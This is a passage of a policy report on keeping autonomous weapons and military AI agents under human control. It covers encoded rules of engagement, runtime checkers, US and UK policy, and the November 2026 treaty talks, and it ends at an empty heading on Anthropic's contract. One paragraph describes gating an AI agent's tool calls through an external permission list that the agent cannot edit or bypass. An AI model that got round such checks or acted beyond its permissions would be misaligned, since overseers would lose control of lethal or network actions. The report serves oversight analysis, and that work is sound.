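### Testing the orders before the mission

Testing the orders before departure avoids some of that pressure. Brutzman and Blais, of the Naval Postgraduate School, and Wu, of the defence company Raytheon, developed a method for doing this, which they call a mission execution ontology. Raytheon's missile division funded the work.

It grew out of work with underwater robots. In the 1990s the school's first vehicle, Phoenix, carried a separate computer meant to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning. It worked in sea tests, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they divided the mission into a limited number of phases and checked every possible outcome.

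The later method adds ethical constraints to this approach. It has three steps, which planners repeat until the orders pass.

Planners divide the mission into phases, each of which can end in success, failure or an exception. An exception is an actual or threatened breach of a constraint. After a success, the robot goes on to the next phase. After a failure, it might try to recover. After an exception, it goes elsewhere, such as to a phase in which it waits for instructions. An eight-phase mission therefore has only 24 phase endings to plan for, and an officer can follow them all on one diagram. The planners write the orders in a command language that people can read and software can translate into different robots' own instructions.

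Software converts the orders into short linked statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Standard tools then search these statements for contradictions and missing requirements, and planners can run queries to check whether the orders meet the rules of engagement.

**Simulating the mission.** The planners watch the orders run in a virtual environment and refine them.

The researchers also want the orders to be digitally signed and encrypted, because a careful proof is of little use if an enemy can send the robot different orders.

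*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) explains that the logical test can confirm that the chosen vehicles are able to complete their goals and that at least some ways of carrying out the mission might succeed. The test can also show that no robot will break a constraint, however the mission is carried out. One such constraint can require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

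The guarantee covers only the model, not the physical world. Planners declare which constraints each vehicle "canIdentify", meaning that the vehicle can recognise a breach before it happens. The proof assumes these declarations are true. The conditions that would reveal an impending breach are described outside the model, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. Orders can therefore pass even if a vehicle's sonar cannot distinguish a fishing boat from a patrol boat.

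Brutzman and colleagues report a subtler problem with the ontology language, which treats a missing fact as possibly just unknown. Suppose a rule requires every attack phase to have an approving commander, and the planner forgets to name one. A person would expect an error, but the software may instead infer that the commander exists and has not been named yet. The language also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If a rule allows only one approving commander and the orders name two, the software may infer that they are the same person. The researchers were exploring another standard, SHACL, to avoid these results. Until something like that is in place, an approval could be missing even when the tool reports no errors.

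### Four naval scenarios

The 2020 work applies the method to four increasingly difficult missions, which are public stand-ins for classified ones. Each leads to a level at which a navy might qualify a robot.

| Scenario | What the robot does | Level of qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor Overboard | Helps a ship's crew recover a sailor | Lifesaving under close coordination with the commander |
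| Lifeboat Tracking | Finds and follows a drifting lifeboat and relays communications | Lifesaving far from the commander |
| Pirate Boats Attack | Overtakes pirates attacking a merchant ship, warns them and, if the situation warrants it, uses lethal force | Lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint |
| Hospital Ship Decoy | Responds to a warship's electronic signals that an enemy has caused to come from a hospital ship | Lifesaving or lethal force amid deception, with human confirmation of what the contact is |

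The hospital ship scenario has two versions. In the first, the robots sense the signals, decide and act. A swarm launches at once and attacks friendly or neutral shipping, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the second, the orders add an orientation stage between observing and deciding. The robot checks the rules of engagement and the identity of every relevant contact, a human confirms the classification, and someone must authorise lethal force. In this version, the mistaken attack is avoided.

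This clearly demonstrates why the order of steps matters, but it is weaker as evidence because it compares two decision diagrams, and the better one contains a stop that the other lacks. A trial with real operators would be needed to find out whether they recognise the deception when the system asks them to confirm.

In the Sailor Overboard simulation, a human and robot team carried out an eight-phase recovery, with a person taking part interactively. A rescue is a sensible place to start and exercises the three kinds of outcome, but nobody has to decide whether to shoot. Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but neither had ethical constraints in its mission software. The sea trials therefore support phased mission control, while the evidence for ROE checking comes from simulation. The 2020 report answers "yes" to its main question, whether qualified robots can correctly follow human orders, but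 its recommendation that the Navy establish a process to qualify them seems closer to what the work supports.

### REGARD and the defence of networks

Computer networks are an easier setting because actions there already have exact names. In *REGARD*, Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), from Mississippi State University and Argonne National Laboratory, wrote a checker for software that detects an intrusion and plans a response. A response can do more damage than the attack, for example by deleting a database to contain an intruder. The paper uses "rules of engagement" to mean an organisation's instructions to its own defensive software, not orders from a military authority, although the mechanism could carry such orders.

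The rules sort actions into three kinds: those the software may take automatically, those that need a human operator's confirmation and those it must never take. A check runs in this order:

1. The planning software sends REGARD a proposed action, its source and its target, such as a request from a certain address to delete a web page.
2. REGARD looks for rules that match all three. A rule can cover a single file or everything beneath a directory.
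3. It passes the action on unchanged, replaces it or refuses it. It can also allow an action and log it for an administrator to examine.
4. If no rule matches, it refuses.

Refusal by default is the safer choice, as Panigrahi and colleagues say, but it requires an expert to foresee every useful action and write a rule for it. Refusal by default also matches how a commander should generally treat an action that a menu of ROE doesn't mention.

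If two rules conflict, REGARD applies the more restrictive one. In the paper's example, one rule forbids deleting anything under "/users" and another allows deletion of "/users/admin". REGARD allows neither deletion. This suits a chain of command in which juniors may tighten their seniors' rules but not loosen them, but it handles specific exceptions less well. If higher headquarters bans entry into territorial waters and later grants it for one strait, the ban will still apply there until someone rewrites it. Whenever staff grant an exception, they would have to remove or narrow the general rule at the same moment, or the force will have either no permission or too much.

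The team demonstrated REGARD on two small examples, a website and a network, each with two rules and two proposed actions. REGARD refused all four actions: deleting product pages, reading an administrator's directory, connecting to a name server and adding a firewall rule.

These refusals are limited evidence that the rules work, because a checker that refuses by default would have refused the same actions without any rules. For the name server, the paper includes the working code, but the printed result has the wording of the default refusal instead of the matching rule, which may be due to editing for publication. The code also has no working way to approve an action, since it would return an empty list if a matching rule allowed one. The paper names human confirmation as one of the three kinds and mentions a web page where an administrator could give an answer, but it does not list confirmation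 among the settings for a rule, which are allow, deny and allow with a log entry.

The public demonstration covers "never" but not "automatic" or "ask a human". A fair test would cover all three and include harmless actions the checker should allow, because without them a program that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### Checking while the system runs

The governor and REGARD test a system's behaviour as it operates, which is called runtime checking. The Naval Postgraduate School does its proofs before the mission. A force could use both, since an early check can find a contradiction while there is still time to fix it, and a runtime check can respond to facts that were unknown when the orders were written.

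Checking some rules requires a record of earlier events. If ROE require a warning before disabling fire, a checker given only the proposed shot cannot determine whether the boat gave one. REGARD's basic input has this limitation because it consists of an action with its source and target. A runtime monitor can check a sequence of events because it tracks the system over time. Sanders describes Dale Scott Caffall's 2005 doctoral work, which proposed writing the requirements for missile-defence software as formal assertions and using a verification tool to test them while the software ran.

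The same arrangement would fit an AI agent that plans with a language model and then calls other programs to act, for example to move a sensor or send an order. Each call has an action and a target, so a separate program can check the call against a list of permissions before it takes effect. This list should be outside the model, because an instruction in the model's prompt may influence which calls it attempts but will not block the ones it makes anyway. The agent must also have no other way to control the equipment and no way to edit the list.

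Someone still has to turn the written ROE into those permissions. Sanders expected politicians, officers and lawyers to write policies in something close to ordinary English, and software to translate them for the machine. A language model is an obvious tool for this now, at least for the parts of ROE that have a definite meaning. But somebody would have to check its translation, like any other AI-written product. Running the rules on cases with known answers is a better test than reading them. For example, a single test with a well-tracked friendly missile would have shown that Sanders's sample rule lacked a threat condition.

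## The case for delegating within limits set by a commander

A commander who sends out a night patrol gives it an area, a task, a time to return and rules on when it may fire, but does not approve each shot. People who favour delegation would handle an autonomous tool in much the same way. They want people to exercise most of their judgement before the tool acts: engineers when they design and test it, lawyers when they review it, senior officers when they write the ROE, and the commander when setting limits on place, time, type of target and authority. The tool can then act within those limits without further approval.

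Encoded rules can enforce some of the limits, but a commander can delegate without translating all the rules of engagement into software. For example, a commander who only partly trusts an uncrewed boat can still send it to an empty stretch of sea for two hours.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes control over a weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and interaction with the weapon during use. Someone who delegates relies mostly on the first two, while someone who approves each shot relies on interaction.

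A decision made in advance can be better informed than one made on the spot. On the morning before a patrol, a commander can study a chart of the fishing grounds, ask a lawyer about a doubtful case and check how the software performed in tests. An operator who has to approve a shot that night may have far less information, and automation bias can lead them to approve it without real scrutiny. The approval can also come too late to stop an incoming missile, or never arrive because an enemy has jammed the link.

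### What the limits do

The uncrewed patrol boat from the earlier invented example can show how much work a limit does. Suppose its software mistakes one innocent vessel in 2,000 for a sanctions breaker and fires on it whenever it has permission. The expected number of wrongful shots is then

> innocent vessels passing per day × days the permission lasts × 1/2,000

| Permission to fire | Innocent vessels passing | Expected wrongful shots |
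|---|---|---|
| One week in a busy strait (200 a day) | 1,400 | 0.7 |
| 12 hours in the same strait | 100 | 0.05 |
| One week in quiet water (10 a day) | 70 | 0.035 |

The software is the same in every row, and the commander cuts the expected harm by more than nine-tenths by choosing a shorter time or an emptier place. But this estimate depends on the error rate, which comes from testing and may be badly wrong if nobody tested the boat in fog. Even then, requiring the boat to report back after one shot would cap the damage.

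The comparison with a human patrol fails when circumstances change. A sergeant who finds a wedding party in the patrol area knows that the orders weren't written with one in mind, and will probably hold fire and call in. A machine will do this only if someone has designed it to. It therefore needs tighter limits than a sergeant with the same task, and they should expire sooner. Some critics, including Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), reject control at the planning stage as too permissive in principle.

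### Rules of engagement for people who use AI

Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) for putting such limits into ROE. Unlike the engineers' proposals, his would mostly bind the people who use the system. Software might enforce some of the rules, but it would not have to.

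He argues that rules for military AI have to combine ethical considerations with the political, legal and military ones that ROE already combine. The rules must also fit the particular use, because a weapon needs different limits from software that manages health care. They must be definite enough to follow but easy to change, as ROE are.

Vestner lists the kinds of rule without drafting any. The wording below is invented, again for the patrol boat.

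| Kind of rule | Possible wording | Who could stop the boat, and what they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | The operator may switch on target recognition only inside area X | The operator, from the boat's position |
| List of tasks | The boat may search, track and warn on its own | The operator, from a report of what the boat is doing |
| Form of control | Within 5 km of a fishing ground, the operator steers and fires directly | The operator, from live video |
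| Time check | Permission lapses after six hours unless the watch officer renews it | The watch officer, by doing nothing |
| Instruction on targets | Never engage a vessel marked as a hospital ship | The boat itself, if it recognises the marking |
| Flagging | The boat reports anything its planners did not expect | The operator, if the boat notices |
| Referral upward | A second shot at the same vessel needs the operation commander's approval | The commander, from the operator's account of the first shot |
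| Legal advice | The commander consults a lawyer before enlarging the area | The commander, on that advice |
| Fresh legal review | No use of an update that adds a new type of target until lawyers have reviewed it | The lawyers and whoever approves the update, from a description of the change |

The time check is perhaps the most useful of these because it fails safely. If the watch officer is busy, asleep or cut off, the boat loses its permission. In Sanders's missile defence design, by contrast, a leader's silence counted as consent. Flagging is the weakest because a system that misreads a situation will often not classify it as unusual.

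This approach is attractive in practice because armed forces already have ROE, lawyers who write them and a procedure for requesting changes. But Vestner notes that forces generally do not distribute full ROE to all ranks, and that soldiers often carry a card with a simplified version. An operator responsible for all nine kinds of rule would need more detail than such a card gives. The lawyers would also have to know what the software can do, or they would write rules that it cannot follow.

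The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, brought legal, military and technical experts together in November 2024 to work on the same idea. *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the resulting policy brief. The main findings in the institute's summary, *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, are that controls must fit the context and that they need thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators. These findings are sensible, but they came from seminars and one worked case. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which operators worked under ROE of this kind.

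### British policy since 2018

The United Kingdom took an early version of this position. In 2018 it treated a weapon's design and the ROE for its use as part of human control, and it discussed the matter in an annex to a concept note on human-machine teaming. The campaign group Article 36 responded in *Shifting definitions?*, urging the government to explain what control people must keep when they apply force to targets "in particular places and at particular points in time".

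The government instead chose the flexible phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Its 2022 policy treats systems that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement as unacceptable, according to Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. The Ministry of Defence's current AI rulebook, *JSP 936*, dates from November 2024. It keeps the phrase and states that meaningful human control is "exercised through" such involvement. The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, it argues, the same concept can turn out well or badly depending on choices made throughout a system's life.

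So British policy doesn't specify who must be able to stop a weapon or the minimum that person must know. Each project has to settle both. A ship's captain who approves every shot could count as context-appropriate involvement, and so perhaps could an admiral who approves an area and a week for the weapon's use.

Ministers have begun to say more openly that some weapons may strike without human approval. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a June blog post, quotes a Financial Times report that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that a human must always be in the loop but indicated that there might be exceptional circumstances. Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* dates a ministry review of the regulations to February 2026. *The UK's Drones Won't Always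 Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), on the aviation website MiGFlug, reports that the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June foresees some future weapons that make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike.

These are secondary accounts, and the last two are weak. If they are right, the change may be smaller than the headlines suggest, because neither the 2022 policy nor the 2024 rulebook required approval of each strike. Making human involvement optional would be a much bigger step, because it would remove the only limit the 2022 policy set.

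Two scientists at the ministry's own laboratory, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, want something firmer. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes their call for systems that require human input "in specific steps of the targeting cycle".

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed public system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". Nothing in the directive requires a person to approve each engagement. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), written for United Nations talks, calls this a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed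 to make "decisions" about targeting. It adds that the machine itself need not assess whether a target is a lawful military objective.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, they check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that adequate test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.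 In the second, they require evidence that trained operators can understand the controls, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment that could cause failures.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though they still go through testing, legal review and ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
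- operator-supervised weapons that protect a base or a crewed vehicle or ship from sudden or massed attack, if they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

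Whether the patrol boat counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. If an operator points out one flotilla and tells the boat to disable the vessels in it, the boat is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to disable any vessel of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group". A commander's limit on target type therefore narrows what the boat may do but does not exempt it from review.

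Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures meant to ensure that the seeker detects only the chosen target when it switches on. If the crew fired the missile differently, it might well lock on to something else. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that could act autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of policy. For these weapons, the human limit depends on the crew's training, and the hardware would not enforce it.

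The directive is less definite about stopping a weapon once it is in action. An operator-supervised weapon must let operators intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, but an autonomous weapon need not be operator-supervised. All autonomous weapons, supervised or not, must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but these are of little use after contact is lost. The interface must also show the system's status, so an operator would see that the boat is armed and tracking. The directive does not require it to show the evidence about the target or who else is nearby.

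Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the senior officials apply these tests, or whether they have ever refused a weapon. In 2023 an official told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

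The directive also does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything else that is not a weapon system, so it will usually not cover software that only ranks targets for a human. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring some of the most consequential AI under review, but officials would have to draw a new line between targeting software and ordinary data tools.

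### The order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's name for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue it, until 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and operational authorities and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A system could meet that definition if somebody corrects it after a bad strike, whereas the 2023 directive is about judgement over the strike itself. The memorandum also says that commanders remain responsible and accountable,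 but in a passage about civil liberties, free speech and unlawful surveillance.

Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon had penalised the AI company Anthropic earlier in the year for rejecting contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The requirement makes military sense because a commander cannot plan around a tool that its maker may switch off. It also means that only the chain of command can stop a system, so the limits written there matter more.

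In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace of the rewrite, warning that it could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. One of his six questions was how the update would prevent friendly fire (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's article appeared. Searches of official pages and the news have found no new directive since the deadline passed. The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest the public can read, and the wording of any replacement on human judgement is unknown.

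Some of the checks done before a weapon is used are getting faster. A Pentagon memorandum of October 2026 on weapons that shoot down or disable drones calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. It bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and it requires officials who refuse a request to document their reasons. These details come from an official release that the St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

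The memorandum does not change the rules for operational use, and refusing to repeat an identical review is reasonable. But some counter-drone weapons will be exempt from the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, so the ordinary legal and safety reviews are the main check on them. If people are to exercise their judgement in advance, they need enough time to do it.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

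US joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know about it from a Bloomberg News report that NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes the current practice as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which this report calls "human on the loop". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

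The same document warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders stay responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for compliance with the law of war and ROE, whatever tool they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

These passages are compatible only if the monitor can intervene. Bloomberg does not report what the monitor would see, how long the monitor would have to act, or whether the monitor could halt an attack without asking a superior. If AI starts an action and the monitor learns of it afterward from a log, the commander is responsible for something nobody could have prevented. A doctrine under which AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it should first specify these details.

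The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement is about current practice, so it doesn't contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future. It also depends on how "autonomous" is defined. Vestner mentions a US anti-ship missile that can reportedly select and engage targets autonomously, but a weapon with that ability may still count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses it only against targets they have chosen.

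### AI agents under observation at Army Cyber Command

US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, is trying a more gradual kind of delegation. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the approach at an Army conference in October 2026, as Riley Ceder reported in Military Times.

Each AI agent has the same work role as a human. Military personnel watch it carry out routine tasks, and the teams of agents check in with the human team every day. A governance board then decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised or must keep a human in the loop. Eubank said all work is "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" for now, so by his account letting agents work alone is still only a plan.

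A commander can give an AI agent permission one task at a time, much as a unit treats a new soldier. This has an advantage over approving a whole system at once, because an agent might earn permission to sort alerts but not to disconnect a server. The decision also rests on what the agent has done in the headquarters where it will work.

The board can partly calculate how long to watch an agent. If the agent makes an error in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that observers see none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, the board needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives *n* of roughly 3/*p*. Ruling out an error rate of one in 100 takes about 300 tasks without a mistake, and one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. This assumes that the observers notice every error and that future tasks resemble past ones. An enemy trying to fool the agent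 will make sure that future tasks are different. Changing the underlying model should arguably restart the count, because the earlier tasks tested a different model.

Agents are harder to supervise because they work so fast. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. A reviewer who could check work ten times faster than a person can do it would still need more than twelve days to check that output. The command will be tempted to let agents work alone because nobody can keep up, even if the agents have not proved reliable.

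The report of the speech gives no error rates, no criteria for the board's decisions, and no example of a task the board has released or refused. It also does not specify who could stop an unsupervised agent between the daily check-ins, or whether the board can take back a permission. ROE could settle these questions, but Directive 3000.09 will not, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

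Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them to the rest of the armed forces, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A planning team called Project Agincourt is to have the command working by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has approved the command's mission, which is to integrate the armed forces and industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly.

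The command would mainly control budgets, purchasing and personnel. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a project office that recommends investments, designs a new purchasing process, and coordinates manpower and force structure with the services. Some of the larger budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. The one-page memo on deadlines that Vincent obtained doesn't mention weapon reviews or ROE, so the current authorities presumably keep responsibility for both.

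Its leaders wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat shows things that no exercise can, but it is a poor place to discover that a weapon exceeds its limits, which is why the 2023 directive requires realistic testing before fielding. If the Senate's version became law, one organisation would both promote these weapons and test them, and its commander would have a strong reason to want them to pass.

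Regional commanders would choose the mix of systems for their own areas and would have to use them within the rules of engagement. They could refuse a weapon or reduce the area or hours in which it operates. To make these decisions well, they would need to know how often the weapon picks the wrong target and in what conditions, and most of that information would come from the organisation that supplied the weapon.

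## The case for a human decision on every use of force

A commander who delegates might approve a patrol area on Monday and find out on Thursday which vessel the boat fired at. Some people object to this even if the commander chose the area well and the software made no mistake. They want a person to decide on each use of force after looking at the particular target, with enough time and information to refuse.

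Public statements for this view often mix three arguments. The legal argument is that the law of war places its duties on people, who must judge the circumstances of an attack. The moral argument is that a human being should make any decision to kill. The practical argument is that current systems make too many mistakes. Better machines would remove only the practical objection, so it matters which argument a speaker relies on.

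### Who owes the duties

An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Attackers must also call off an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. A person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where, and so can hardly take precautions for the particular target or call off the attack if that target is unlawful.

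Defenders of delegation can reply that a commander who approves the use of force in a given area for a week has also planned an attack, and can weigh the likely harm to civilians over that week. This is roughly the US government's position.

The reply is weaker when the facts change after the approval. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a soldier can surrender in a second. Georgia Haines is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), she doubts that autonomous weapons can tell these soldiers from those still fighting, because the weapons do not understand "the contextual signals" as a human does.

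Haines was speaking of the technology she sees today, so her doubt is partly practical. The ICRC's complaint in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), that these weapons are unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, is also partly practical. Engineers could in principle fix both problems. The remaining dispute would be whether a commander may rely on a machine to recognise surrender, as commanders already rely on a fuse or a guidance system. Someone who holds the strict view would say no, because recognising surrender is a legal judgement and the law requires a person to make it. Test results cannot settle that dispute, but states could by changing the law.

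### The moral argument and its price

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would be "crossing a moral red line", as WGCU reports. The ICRC wants states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". Pope Leo XIV has urged quick action.

A soldier can see that the target is a human being, can let him go when the law would allow the shot, and has to live with the result. A machine does none of this, no matter how well it follows its rules of engagement or how few errors it makes.

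This position could lead to more wrongful attacks. Suppose a force faces 1,000 decisions a year on whether to attack, and people get 20 of them wrong by attacking somebody they should have spared. If a machine would get 50 wrong, the practical and moral arguments both support leaving the decisions to people. If a later machine would get only five wrong, the practical argument favours the machine, and anyone who holds to the moral argument must accept 15 more wrongful attacks a year. Some people would accept them, much as they would want a judge to pass sentence even if software were more consistent. Others, including Arkin if his hopes for robots came true, would think sparing the 15 victims matters more than having a person decide.

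Nobody has shown that such a machine exists. But people whose only argument is that machines are unreliable should say what they would do if one did exist.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often phrase this demand as "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed legal definition, but "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who presses a button without knowing what it will do. On the strict view, the test is whether the person could realistically have refused the particular attack.

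The main organisations ask for somewhat less than a human decision on every use of force. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to A News. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

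| Position | Force against people | Force against objects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict view | A person decides each time | A person decides each time |
| Stop Killer Robots | No autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons only under meaningful control and other limits |
| ICRC | No autonomous weapons that directly target people | Autonomous weapons only if predictable, and under limits |
| US directive | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, with fewer senior reviews for some defensive weapons |

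A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems, because a person still formally decides. WGCU describes AI-assisted weapons that have hit targets in Ukraine and Gaza under remote human control. If software gives an operator a name and a location without the evidence behind them, the operator has no basis for refusing. Anyone who takes the legal or moral argument seriously should therefore also want rules ensuring that operators of these systems can see why the software selected a target, have time to check, and are free to say no. Without such rules, an armed force could keep a person in the loop who no longer serves most of their purpose.

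### Incoming missiles

The standard objection is that some ships and cities would have no defence against missiles if a person had to approve every interception. Sanders wanted automated rules for missile defence.

The ICRC and the campaign can mostly avoid this problem because their prohibitions concern weapons aimed at people. A gun that shoots down missiles would instead fall under their restrictions, which could confine it to one place, limit how long it runs and require an operator who can switch it off. The crew would then make the human decision when they activate the system, which amounts to delegation within limits.

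That seems a reasonable concession. A missile can't surrender and has nobody aboard, so the moral argument hardly applies and a person has less to judge at the last moment. The remaining practical risk is that the system mistakes something else for a missile.

Crewed vehicles are a harder case. If the same system fires at an aircraft, it aims at an object but kills a pilot. The uncrewed patrol boat in the invented example aims at a rudder, but the crew is a few metres away. It is debatable whether either weapon "directly" targets humans, and a treaty would have to settle the question. The strict view is simpler because it requires a person to decide whenever somebody may be aboard.

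The argument from speed also applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. A force planning its own strike, unlike a ship under missile attack, can usually choose the timing and so leave time for a human decision.

### The treaty talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

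Before the convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and 163 had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in October calling for negotiations. Even Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones and has a use for such weapons, was among the states that backed or would accept a protocol, as LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports, citing The Guardian.

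The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November.

Countries at the UN talks agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted what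 it saw as a missed opportunity.

Existing law still applies to these weapons, but no new treaty rule is likely before 2028. Even if states agree on a text, it might not require a person to decide every use of force. The president expects the talks to clarify which weapons can be prohibited under humanitarian law and which can only be regulated. This is closer to the ICRC's position than to the strict one.

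Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did. The countries that make most of these weapons would probably not join, but the treaty could still be useful. WGCU points out that the United States never ratified the landmine ban but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks.

### Anthropic's contract

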